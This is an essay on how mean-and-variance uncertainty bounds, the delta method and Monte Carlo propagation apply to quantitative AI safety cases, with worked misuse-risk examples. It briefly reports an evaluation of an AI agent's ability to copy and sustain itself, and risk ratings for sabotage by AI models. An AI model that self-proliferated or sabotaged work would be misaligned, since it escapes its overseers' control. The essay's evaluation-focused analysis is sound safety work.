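# How trustworthy are moment-based uncertainty bounds in AI safety cases?

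## How uncertain numbers enter an AI safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety cases came into formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has drafted safety case templates for AI systems, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. A typical case is structured as a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and test results or expert judgments at the bottom.

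Some of those claims rest on a number. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an imaginary developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards running, adds no more than some threshold T of expected large-scale harm. The developer multiplies the expected number of misuse attempts per year by the expected damage per success and by the probability that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long attackers are willing to keep working. It then subtracts the same product for a world without the assistant. Experts guess the number of attempts and the damage. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, supplies the time it takes to get around them. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters", so a reader can conclude little from a figure below T without also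 knowing how far above T the true figure could plausibly lie.

One way to handle an uncertain risk is to use a moment-based uncertainty bound. The analyst summarises the risk by its mean and variance, then uses them to calculate a limit that the risk should rarely exceed. The method needs very little information and fits on one page. But it relies on several approximations, some of which push the limit too low and others too high.

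### Terms

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the values a quantity might have. Its mean is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities, and its variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians call such summaries moments. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. In metrology, the science of measurement, it is called the standard uncertainty when the distribution expresses uncertainty about a quantity. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which has no units. If a developer expects 40 attempts a year, with a standard uncertainty of 20, the coefficient of variation is 0.5.

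A coverage interval is a range that contains the quantity with a stated probability, given the information used. An upper limit is a one-sided bound that the quantity exceeds with at most a stated probability, such as 5%. A 5% limit is therefore still correct if the true chance of exceeding it is one in a million, but it may be useless because it is so high that no system could pass. The exceedance probability is the chance that the quantity lies above a fixed value, such as the threshold T.

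### Uncertainty about a risk is not variation in outcomes

Even if we knew for certain that a deployed system causes one serious incident a year on average, the number of incidents would still vary from year to year. If incidents arrive independently, about 37% of years would have none and 8% would have three or more.

Now suppose that the rate itself is uncertain, and an analyst gives an upper limit of two incidents a year, at 5%. The 5% applies to the rate, not to the number of incidents in a given year. If the rate is two, about a third of all years will have more than two incidents, not one in twenty.

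A probability known to be 1% and a probability equally likely to be 0 or 2% give the same forecast for one attempt. The forecasts differ when the same unknown probability governs many attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the known 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and the uncertain version gives 43%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so under the uncertain version successes are less likely to occur but more numerous on average when they do.

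*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2024 evaluation of an AI agent on self-proliferation tasks (roughly, whether it can set up and sustain copies of itself). The evaluators split each task into milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each one. They reported the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% credible interval, a coverage interval obtained by updating a prior distribution on the data. This limit applied to the probability that one complete trial succeeds. It did not cover the probability of at least one success in a series of attempts, which can be much higher. At 0.1% per trial, a thousand independent trials have a 63% chance of at least one success.

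In a contrasting example, Clymer and colleagues simulate many deployments in which attackers start at random times and a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) suddenly becomes available. Outcomes vary from run to run while the model's parameters stay at their example values. The spread of outcomes does not show whether the experts guessed the number of attempts correctly, however many runs are added. How much confidence a reader should place in the whole argument is a separate question, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

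### The calculation in four steps

1. Describe the inputs. Each input quantity gets a mean and a standard uncertainty, and ideally the analyst also records which inputs tend to be high or low together.
2. Choose the formula that turns the inputs into a risk.
3. Approximate the mean and variance of the output. The usual tool is the delta method, which replaces the formula with its tangent at one point, normally the means of the inputs. The variance of a straight-line function is easy to compute.
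4. Convert the mean and variance into an upper limit, by adding some number k of standard deviations to the mean.

The choice of k depends on what the analyst is willing to assume about the shape of the output's distribution. If the output follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), a 5% limit needs k of about 1.64. Cantelli's inequality assumes nothing about the shape. It caps the chance that the output is k or more standard deviations above the mean at 1/(1+k²), so a 5% limit needs k = √19, or about 4.36.

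That cap is a theorem about the true mean and variance. If an analyst uses a variance that is too small, the resulting limit may fail far more often than 5% of the time, and nothing in step 4 would reveal the error. Because the cap is a theorem, it is easy to trust the whole calculation too much.

No value of k can correct for a wrong formula. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites evidence that multiplying milestone success rates can understate how often agents succeed from start to finish. It also points out that the chosen milestones need not be the only route to the goal. The formula does not account for an agent that finds a shortcut.

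### The five-factor chain

One example is enough to test each step. Let R be the expected number of serious misuse incidents per year:

$$R = A \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

Here A is the number of attempts per year and $p_1$ is the probability that an attempt gets past the safeguards. The other three probabilities are each conditional on the earlier steps having happened: $p_2$ is the probability that the assistant's help yields a workable plan, $p_3$ that the attacker carries the plan out, and $p_4$ that the result is serious.

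The actual sizes of these numbers do not matter for the mathematics, so divide each factor by its own mean. Write $X_1$ to $X_5$ for the scaled factors and $R_0$ for the product of the five original means. Then

$$R / R_0 = X_1 X_2 X_3 X_4 X_5$$

and each X is positive with mean 1. In the five-factor chain the factors are also independent, and each has a coefficient of variation of 1, so each scaled factor has a standard deviation of 1 as well. A value of 3 for the product means three times the central estimate. If $R_0$ is 0.01 incidents a year, that is 0.03.

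A coefficient of variation of 1 is arguably modest for AI misuse. A lognormal factor (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with mean 1 and coefficient of variation 1 has a central 90% range of about 0.18 to 2.8. If the mean is 100 attempts a year, that means being 90% sure that the number lies between about 18 and 280. Few people could honestly claim to know the number of would-be attackers more precisely than that. However, a probability can only have a coefficient of variation of 1 if its mean is one half or less, so the assumption requires each of the four conditional steps to succeed no more than half the time on average.

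Published risk models have much the same form. Clymer and colleagues multiply attempts, damage and success probability, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of actors, attempts per actor and conditional success probabilities. The chain's most optimistic assumption is that its factors are independent, because a jailbreak that becomes public would probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate.

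When four of the five factors are fixed, the output is linear in the fifth. It is not linear when two factors vary together. If one is 1+a and the other is 1+b, their product is 1+a+b+ab, which includes the nonlinear term ab. Expanding the product of all five factors gives 32 terms: the constant, five single deviations and 26 products of deviations. The tangent keeps the constant and the single deviations and drops the 26 products.

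The tangent approximation is accurate for small deviations. If every factor is 1% above its mean, the product is 1.051 and the tangent gives 1.05. But deviations in this chain are typically about as large as the means. If every factor is doubled, the true product is 32, while the tangent gives 6. If every factor is halved, the true product is about 0.03, while the tangent gives −1.5, a negative number of incidents. Because the factors are independent, the 26 neglected terms average out to zero and the mean of the product is exactly 1, but those terms still contribute to the variance.

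### What published safety cases quantify

Most AI safety cases make little use of uncertain numbers. Feakins and colleagues judge that the "vast majority" of safety case analyses by alignment researchers are qualitative. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a similar habit in the wider literature on catastrophic AI risk, where authors usually convey uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios, without an explicit probability model.

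Anthropic's reports, which come close to being safety cases, state their overall conclusions in words. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misaligned autonomous actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four threats. It rated the risk from automated research and development "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which gives a level of risk and a level of uncertainty but no rule for combining them.

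Numbers do appear further down. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a Claude model stripped of its safeguards. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, against 25% for the internet-only group. Anthropic divided the scores to get an uplift of 2.53 times and compared that with a threshold of 2.8, but gave no interval for the ratio. If the Opus 4 score moves by 13 points either way and the control score stays fixed, the ratio runs from 2.0 to 3.0. That range includes the threshold, even before allowing for uncertainty in the control score. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42% ± 11%, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.1, well below the threshold.

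Anthropic had already put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them, and it did not use the 2.53 to exempt the model from any. But the 2.53 is a safety-relevant ratio of two uncertain numbers, and their uncertainty was not carried through the division.

The February report also repeats a forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast could be used as a factor in a chain if the other factors also had numbers.

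Even a correct calculation needs decent inputs. For automated research, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought so. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

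By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the technical document that accompanies the model's release), it attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A moment-based bound also rises with uncertainty, but by a calculated amount. If the mean stays the same and the variance increases, the upper limit goes up. With a verbal rating, an outsider has no way to check whether a one-level increase was the right amount.

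The August risk report estimates each risk by multiplying its probability of occurrence, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of harm left unmitigated. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this an accounting identity, fine "if you could measure these things". However, the inputs are phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which can't be multiplied.

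Clymer and colleagues do report a number, and they handle its uncertainty with conservative choices throughout. They worry that too much conservatism amounts to crying wolf, and the five-factor chain illustrates the problem. Suppose all five factors are lognormal and a cautious analyst sets each one at the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The product of those values is about 167 times the central estimate. The value that the product itself has a 5% chance of exceeding is about 3.8 times the central estimate, so being cautious about each factor separately inflates the answer by a factor of more than 40.

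Neighbouring fields already use moment-based methods. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) uses Cantelli's inequality to bound the chance that a planned path breaks a safety constraint, given a mean and a variance. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same inequality in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, to keep costs within a risk limit. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) approximates the mean and variance of the risk a learning agent believes it faces, and uses the delta method to show that the approximations converge.

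None of the AI safety cases, risk reports and system cards examined here uses the delta method or a moment-based tail bound, though the sample includes none from OpenAI or Google. There is therefore no established practice to assess, and the question is which one to adopt. The alternatives to a moment-based bound are verbal grades, stacked conservative guesses, credible limits like the one in the 2024 agent evaluation, and Monte Carlo propagation, which draws many sets of inputs from their distributions and computes the risk for each. The advantage of a moment-based bound is that it needs only a mean and a standard uncertainty for each independent input. In the five-factor chain, every mean and standard uncertainty is 1, and the first step is to apply the delta method to these values.

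## The delta method and its errors

Take a formula f with a single input X, which has mean μ and standard uncertainty u. Close to μ, the curve nearly coincides with its tangent:

$$f(X) \approx f(\mu) + f'(\mu)\,(X - \mu)$$

Here f′(μ), the derivative, is the slope of the curve at μ. The deviation X − μ averages zero, so the right-hand side has mean f(μ). The constant f(μ) adds nothing to the variance, and multiplying a quantity by a slope multiplies its variance by the slope squared. Writing E for the mean and Var for the variance,

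$$E[f(X)] \approx f(\mu), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f(X)] \approx f'(\mu)^2\,u^2$$

Suppose a filter misses a fraction p of harmful requests, and an attacker has to get two requests past it. If the misses are independent for a given p, the attacker succeeds with probability p². Suppose p has a mean of 0.1 and a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The slope of p² at 0.1 is 0.2, so the delta method gives a probability of 0.01 with a standard uncertainty of 0.004. The exact mean is 0.0104 and, if p is normally distributed, the exact standard uncertainty is 0.00404, so both errors are small enough to ignore.

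With several inputs the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. Write $f_i$ for the slope in the direction of input i, with the other inputs held at their means. The deviation of the output is then a sum of terms $f_i (X_i - \mu_i)$. Squaring that sum and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] \approx \sum_i f_i^2 u_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

The covariance Cov is the average product of two inputs' deviations. It is positive when the two inputs tend to be high together. If the inputs are independent, the second sum is zero.

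### Second-order terms

The next refinement is to keep the curvature, by adding ½f″(μ)(X − μ)² to the tangent. A squared deviation averages u² and not zero, so the mean moves:

$$E[f(X)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,u^2$$

For p², the second derivative is 2, the correction is u², and the formula is exact. The correction is 0.0004 when the standard uncertainty is 0.02, and 0.01 when it is 0.1. In the second case, the true chance of getting two requests through is double the squared mean. Uncertainty about the filter makes the attack more likely to succeed here because the curve bends upwards. Where a curve bends downwards, plugging in the mean gives too high a figure.

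For several inputs the correction to the mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j f_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the second derivative with respect to inputs i and j, and the covariance of an input with itself is its variance.

The variance is messier. If the inputs are independent and normal, the largest additional terms are

$$\sum_i \sum_j \left[\tfrac{1}{2} f_{ij}^2 + f_i f_{ijj}\right] u_i^2 u_j^2$$

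where $f_{ijj}$ is a third derivative, taken once in input i and twice in input j. Normality does real work in this formula. A skewed input brings in its third moment as well, and the spread of a squared deviation depends on the fourth. So an analyst who moves to second order may need to know more than a mean and a standard uncertainty for each input.

### The chain, step by step

The five-factor chain is easier to handle because a product is linear in each factor taken separately.

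1. The slope with respect to $X_1$ is $X_2X_3X_4X_5$. At the means this is 1, and the other four slopes are also 1.
2. Each factor has a standard uncertainty of 1, so each contributes 1² × 1² = 1 to the variance.
3. The total is 5. The standard deviation is √5, or 2.24 means.

The exact variance takes no longer to calculate. A factor with mean 1 and variance 1 has a mean square of 2. For independent factors, the mean of a product is the product of the means, so the mean square of the whole chain is 2⁵ = 32. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 31, so the standard deviation is 5.57 times the mean. The delta method gives less than a sixth of this variance and about 40% of the standard deviation.

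The other 26 units of variance come from the 26 products of deviations that the tangent approximation omits. Each product has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the rest. Ten are products of two deviations, ten of three, five of four and one of all five. Adding second-order terms includes only the ten products of two, which raises the variance to 15 and the standard deviation to 3.87, still 30% below the true value.

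The second-order correction to the chain's mean is zero. *On the linearisation of a measurement model* (2022) proposed a quick test of whether the tangent is good enough, in which the linear approach is legitimate when it introduces little bias into the estimate. The chain passes this test because the tangent introduces no bias into its estimate, but the standard deviation is still wrong by a factor of 2.5.

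The size of the error depends mostly on the coefficient of variation. If every factor has coefficient of variation c, the delta variance is 5c² and the exact variance is (1 + c²)⁵ − 1.

| Coefficient of variation of each factor | Delta standard deviation, in means | Exact standard deviation, in means | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 22% |
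| 1 | 2.24 | 5.57 | 60% |
| 2 | 4.47 | 55.9 | 92% |

The delta method is excellent when inputs are known to within 10%, and probably good enough for most purposes at 30%. It is less accurate for longer chains of factors. For a product of ten factors, each with a coefficient of variation of 1, it gives a standard deviation of 3.2 times the mean, while the exact value is 32 times the mean.

A standard deviation that is too small does not always produce a limit that is too low. Suppose the five factors are lognormal, and the analyst treats the output as a bell curve and adds 1.64 delta-method standard deviations to the mean. The limit is then 4.7 times the mean, and the chain exceeds it 3.9% of the time, which is within the intended 5%. This works only because two errors happen to offset each other. The delta method underestimates the standard deviation, but the real distribution has most of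 its mass near zero and a very long tail, so the bell curve sets the 5% limit too high for a given standard deviation. At the 1% level the errors no longer offset. The calculated limit is 6.2 times the mean, the correct one is 13.4 times the mean, and the chain exceeds the calculated limit nearly three times as often as it should.

### Best guesses that are not means

All of this assumes the analyst knows the mean of each factor. People asked for a best guess often give something else, such as the median, the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. For a skewed quantity like the number of attackers, the median can be well below the mean.

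A lognormal factor with mean 1 and coefficient of variation 1 has a median of 1/√2, or 0.707. Suppose the experts supply the medians of five such factors and the analyst centers the Taylor expansion on them.

1. The central estimate is the product of the medians, 0.707⁵ = 0.18.
2. The slope for each factor is the product of the other four medians, 0.707⁴ = 0.25.
3. The variance is 5 × 0.25² × 1² = 0.3125, so the standard deviation is 0.56.

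The true mean is 1 and the true standard deviation is 5.57. The central estimate is less than a fifth of the true mean, and the estimated standard deviation is a tenth of the true one. An analyst who remembers only that each factor is "uncertain by 100%", and applies that percentage to the median, gets an even smaller standard deviation of 0.40.

This time the normal approximation gives a limit that is too low. The limit is 1.1 times the mean, and the chain exceeds it about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

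Strictly speaking, step 1 misuses the method. Deviations from the median do not average zero, so the tangent has a mean of 0.54, not 0.18. The mistake is easy to make because the formula can be computed with medians as well as means. It is also easy to correct if the analyst is willing to assume a lognormal shape, since multiplying each median by √(1 + c²) then converts it to a mean. In the chain, this raises each input by a factor of 1.41 and the product by a factor of 5.7.

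Experts may be reporting an even lower value. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites research on expert elicitation which found that people tend to report the mode of their beliefs, the single most likely value. Each lognormal factor in the chain has a mode of 0.35. Expanding at the modes gives a central estimate of 0.0055 times the chain's mean, with a standard deviation of 0.035 times the mean. The resulting "5%" limit is 0.063 times the mean, and the chain exceeds it 71% of the time.

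The cyber-risk model avoids this mistake. It treats the best guess m as a mode, calculates the mean as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the low and high ends of a range, and then samples from the fitted distributions. A safety case that multiplies best guesses should at least make clear which kind of best guess the experts gave.

### Flat points and small denominators

If the slope of a formula is zero at the point of expansion, the delta method gives a variance of zero, however uncertain the input is. Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, give the example of $X_1^2 + X_2^2$, where each input has a best estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The slope is zero at those estimates, so the first-order result is 0 with an uncertainty of 0, which implies that the sum is known exactly even though both inputs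 are uncertain.

Second-order terms fully correct the error in this case. Each square averages 25 millionths, so the sum averages 50 millionths, and its standard deviation is also 50 millionths. Bich and Pennecchi got the same values from the exact solution and from Monte Carlo propagation. When they moved $X_1$ away from the flat point to 0.010, the first-order result was 100 ± 100 millionths, while the correct result was 150 ± 112. At $X_1 = 0.050$, the first-order result was 2,500 ± 500 and the correct one was 2,550 ± 502, which is close enough for almost any purpose. The tangent approximation works once the distance from the flat point is large compared with the uncertainty.

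A chain of probabilities can also have a flat point. The slope for each factor is the product of all the others, so if two of the central values are zero, every slope is zero and the delta method gives a risk of 0 ± 0. This can happen when the analyst plugs in modes or observed frequencies. For example, both frequencies would be zero if a red team never got past the safeguards and nobody in a second exercise produced a workable plan. It cannot happen with the true means of uncertain probabilities, because a probability with a mean of zero is certainly zero.

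Ratios have the opposite problem, because their slopes can become very large. The slope of a/b is 1/b with respect to a and −a/b² with respect to b. When b is small, a slight change in b changes the ratio a lot, and an increase changes it by a very different amount than an equal decrease.

Anthropic's uplift figure is a ratio of this sort, a score of 63% divided by a control score of 25%, or about 2.5. If the control score were 15%, the ratio would be 4.2, but the tangent approximation gives 3.5. If it were 35%, the ratio would be 1.8, but the approximation gives 1.5. The tangent is too low on both sides, so the mean of the ratio is higher than the ratio of the means. To second order, it is higher by a factor of 1 + c², where c is the coefficient of variation of the denominator. If, for illustration, the control score had a standard uncertainty of 10 points, the mean ratio would be about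 2.9, which is above Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

A ratio has no finite variance if its denominator has any appreciable chance of being arbitrarily close to zero, as happens when the denominator follows a bell curve. The delta method still produces a number for that variance. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses the delta method to put an upper bound on the risk in a selected group of patients, which is a ratio of two estimates. When the denominator is extremely small, for instance below 15/n for a sample of n patients (0.01 when n is 1,500), the paper switches to a more conservative bound. A safety case that reports ratios could adopt a similar rule, though the right cutoff would depend on the data.

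### When the method overstates uncertainty

In the examples so far, the delta method has mostly understated uncertainty. It can also overstate it, and the clearest case comes from conservation biology.

Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, models the logarithm of a population's size as a random walk with a steady drift, and asks how precisely a limited series of counts can estimate the probability of extinction by some future date. Over a wide range of conditions, that probability is close to Φ(−w). Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and w measures how far from extinction the population is expected to end up, relative to its random fluctuations. At w = 0, this approximation gives an extinction probability of one half.

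With many observations, the variance of the estimate of w is roughly the forecast horizon divided by the length of the record. For a 50-year forecast from 50 years of counts, the variance is 1. The slope of the S-curve at its centre is about 0.4, so the delta method gives the estimated probability a variance of 1/(2π), or 0.159. The true variance is 1/12, or 0.083, because a standard normal variable passed through Φ is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1.

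Extending the forecast to 100 years doubles the delta variance to 0.318. This is impossible, because a quantity confined between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 1/4, which it reaches only by being 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The true variance is 0.116. Hakoyama shows that, with plenty of observations, the delta variance exceeds 1/4 once the forecast horizon is longer than about 1.57 times the length of the record.

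This happens because an S-curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1, while its tangent at the centre keeps the same slope. At w = 2, the extinction probability is 2%, but the tangent gives −30%.

The delta method exaggerates the uncertainty of a middling risk but can badly understate the uncertainty of a small one. With the same S-curve and a variance of 1 for the estimate of w, a true w of 3 gives an extinction probability of 0.13%. The curve is nearly flat there and rises steeply to one side, so the delta method gives a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points when the actual standard deviation is 4.9 points, eleven times as large. The estimated probability also averages 1.7%, about thirteen times the true one. Developers who argue that a catastrophe is very unlikely are estimating a small risk, so this understatement applies to them.

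The delta method can also give an impossible variance for the five-factor chain. Suppose the central estimate is one serious incident a year, and the safety case reports the probability of at least one incident in a year, which is $1 - e^{-R}$. At the means, the slope of this probability with respect to each factor is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. The delta variance is 5 × 0.37² = 0.68, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82, but the standard deviation of a probability cannot exceed 0.5. The delta method overstates the uncertainty in this probability, although it understated the uncertainty in R, from which the probability is calculated.

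Second-order terms make the estimate worse in this example. The curve bends downwards in every factor, and the correction to the mean is −0.92. Adding this to the plug-in value of 0.63 gives an impossible average probability of −0.29. Extra Taylor series terms help when deviations are small, but the deviations here are too large.

Knowing the mean gives a tighter ceiling on the variance. *Clustering and Expected Seat-Share for District Maps* (2019), a study of electoral boundaries, uses Bhatia and Davis's inequality, which says that a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). A probability with a mean of 1% therefore has a standard deviation of at most 10%. More generally, a quantity with a known minimum and maximum has a variance of at most (maximum − μ)(μ − minimum). *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) applies this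 general version to the reliability of prediction sets.

Analysts should compare any delta variance with this ceiling, which takes a few seconds, but the check catches only overestimates. If the four probabilities in the chain, without the number of attempts, each have a mean of one half, their product has a mean of 1/16 and can have a true variance of 15/256, exactly at the ceiling. In that case the delta method gives 4/256, which passes the check but is just over a quarter of the true variance. For the full chain, the ceiling is usually too high to be useful. With a mean of 0.01 incidents a year and at most 1,000 attempts, it allows a standard deviation 316 times the mean.

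Taking logarithms is a natural way to handle a product because it turns the chain into a sum. If the analyst knows the mean and variance of each factor's logarithm, the moments of the sum are exact and the delta method is not needed. But if the analyst has only ordinary means and standard uncertainties and uses the delta method to convert them, each logarithm gets a variance of 1 instead of the correct 0.69 for a lognormal factor, and the sum is centred at 0 instead of −1.73. Converting back gives a 5% limit of about 40 times the mean, whereas the correct limit is 3.8 times the mean.

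For probabilities, the usual transformation is the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. Hakoyama tested delta intervals on the logit scale for 2,688 combinations of growth rate, variability, starting size, horizon and record length, with 10,000 simulated estimates for each. A 95% interval should miss the true value 5% of the time. These intervals missed it 8.5% of the time on average, but the miss rate ranged from 0.02% to essentially 100% depending on the combination. The results were most erratic where extinction was nearly certain or nearly impossible. An interval Hakoyama built from the exact distributions of the estimates, without a tangent approximation, missed between 4.4% and 7.6% of the time.

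### A correction to the metrologists' own guide

Measurement scientists have used the first-order formula for decades and call it the law of propagation of uncertainty. It appears in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which dates from 1995. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations including ISO, maintains the guide. ISO counts 747 standards that refer to the GUM series.

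On 23 January 2025, Walter Bich, convenor of the working group responsible for the GUM, told the committee that the guide contained an apparent inconsistency that had "previously gone unnoticed". According to the minutes of JCGM's *27th Meeting* (2025), the inconsistency concerned nonlinear models, where curvature shifts the estimate as well as the uncertainty. The shift in the estimate could be significant when the curvature is strong. One example in the guide handled this shift correctly, but the main text did not.

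The correct example concerns a column of liquid in a manometer, an instrument for measuring pressure. If the measuring device leans by a small angle β, the true height is the reading multiplied by cos β. The best estimate of the angle is zero, where the cosine has zero slope, so a first-order calculation gives no correction. But a lean in either direction makes the reading too high, so the errors cannot cancel. The guide therefore multiplies the reading by 1 − ½u²(β). For a one-metre column and a standard uncertainty of 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, this correction lowers the reading by 0.2 millimetres.

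Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, lists the places where the guide deals with nonlinearity. The main text gave the second-order terms for the uncertainty in a note but never mentioned the matching correction to the estimate. A reader who followed the note would have widened the interval but left it centred on the uncorrected estimate.

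Bich, Callegaro and Pennecchi had already examined a related question in *Non-linear models and best estimates in the GUM* (2006), which was whether to average repeated measurements and then apply the formula, or apply the formula to each measurement and then average the results. The two methods give different answers when the formula is nonlinear, and the GUM suggested that the second might be better in that case. Bich and his colleagues argued that the second method was inconsistent with the guide's own framework, though preferable when the inputs themselves vary at random.

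Some committee members were unhappy to hear about the new problem. Erik Oehlenschlaeger, who represented the organisation of laboratory accreditation bodies, worried that 10,000 calibration laboratories might have to recalculate their uncertainties. Mercè Ferrés Hernández of ISO asked why the matter was urgent when the document had been in use since 2008. Bich replied that the change was conceptually very significant but would have minimal effect on laboratories, because routine calibrations do not normally involve higher-order terms.

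He is surely right about calibration laboratories. If the denominator of a ratio has a relative standard uncertainty of 0.1%, curvature shifts the estimate by one part in a million. But the shift grows with the square of the uncertainty, and AI risk estimates are much more uncertain. In the example of the filter and the two requests, a coefficient of variation of 1 doubled the estimate. An AI developer who ignored these terms, as the laboratories do, would be doing so with inputs that are perhaps a thousand times less precise.

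JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a committee draft dated 25 July, adds a note that requires higher-order terms in the estimate when the nonlinearity is significant. For independent normal inputs, the correction is half the sum of each second derivative times the variance of that input. The draft also revises a worked example on calibrating a gauge block, a metal block used as a standard of length. In that example the correction to the estimate is zero, but two second-order terms in the uncertainty are too large to neglect. The same thing happened in the five-factor chain, where the mean was right but the variance was wrong.

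In the motivation document, Bich concedes one objection to moving the guide's estimate away from the most probable value. When a nonlinear formula produces a skewed distribution, the mean can lie far from the most probable value, which may be closer to the truth. Bich answers that the GUM works with means and standard deviations, which are the two numbers that can be carried from one calculation into the next. The argument is at least as good for risk, because expected harm is a mean, and a developer who reports the most probable harm instead will usually report a smaller figure.

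Bich and Pennecchi presented the amendment at a conference in October 2025 and called it "a first in thirty years". Its final circulation to the member organisations began in December, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). ISO approved the three-page amendment, *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), on 27 July 2026, and the Swedish standards catalogue lists it as valid.

Bich writes that the corrected formula agrees with Monte Carlo propagation if the terms beyond second order are negligible. But in the five-factor chain, those terms make up 16 of the 31 units of variance. When the two methods give different results for a nonlinear model, the committee treats Monte Carlo as the gold standard.

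## Linear and Monte Carlo propagation compared in measurement science

Monte Carlo propagation was slow to enter metrologists' guidance. A 1992 draft of the GUM named it as an example of the numerical methods analysts would generally need where the linear approximation fails, but the published guide mentions only "other analytical or numerical methods". JCGM eventually supplied instructions in a supplement to the GUM, *Propagation of distributions using a Monte Carlo method* (2008), which metrologists cite as JCGM 101 and which also recounts this history.

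In the supplement, JCGM solves four measurement problems with both the GUM's usual method and Monte Carlo, and solves some of them exactly too. All four reappear in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2024), a committee draft of worked examples. An ISO/IEC draft guide of such examples was open for comment until May 2026. Nobody can look up the right answer for an AI risk estimate, so problems with known answers are useful for seeing how the usual method goes wrong.

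### The two procedures

The GUM's usual method first uses the delta method to get an estimate and a standard uncertainty for the output. It then assumes that the output follows a bell curve, so a 95% coverage interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard uncertainties. If some of the uncertainties come from only a few readings, the analyst instead uses a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Metrologists often call the two steps together the linear method. The steps can fail separately, since the output may not follow a bell curve even when the variance is correct.

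Monte Carlo propagation replaces both parts:

1. Choose a number of trials, M.
2. Draw a value for every input from its probability distribution, and do this M times. If some inputs depend on each other, draw them together from a joint distribution.
3. Put each set of inputs through the formula, which gives M outputs.
4. Sort the outputs from smallest to largest.
5. Take their average as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
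6. Read the coverage interval off the sorted list. With a million outputs, the 950,000th is a limit that the quantity exceeds 5% of the time.

For a two-sided 95% interval, the analyst can cut 2.5% of the outputs from each end of the sorted list or take the shortest stretch of the list that contains 95% of them. The two intervals are the same for a symmetric distribution and can differ a lot for a skewed one.

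This procedure needs a full distribution for every input, where the linear method needs only two numbers, but it doesn't need slopes or a bell curve. JCGM gives default distributions for analysts who know very little about an input. Analysts who know only a lower and an upper limit should use a rectangular distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely. Those who know only an estimate and a standard uncertainty should use a bell curve. Those who know only a best estimate of something that can't be negative should use an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls steadily. An exponential distribution always has a coefficient of variation of 1, so the five-factor chain has the same mean and variance as a chain of five non-negative factors for which the analyst knows only a best estimate.

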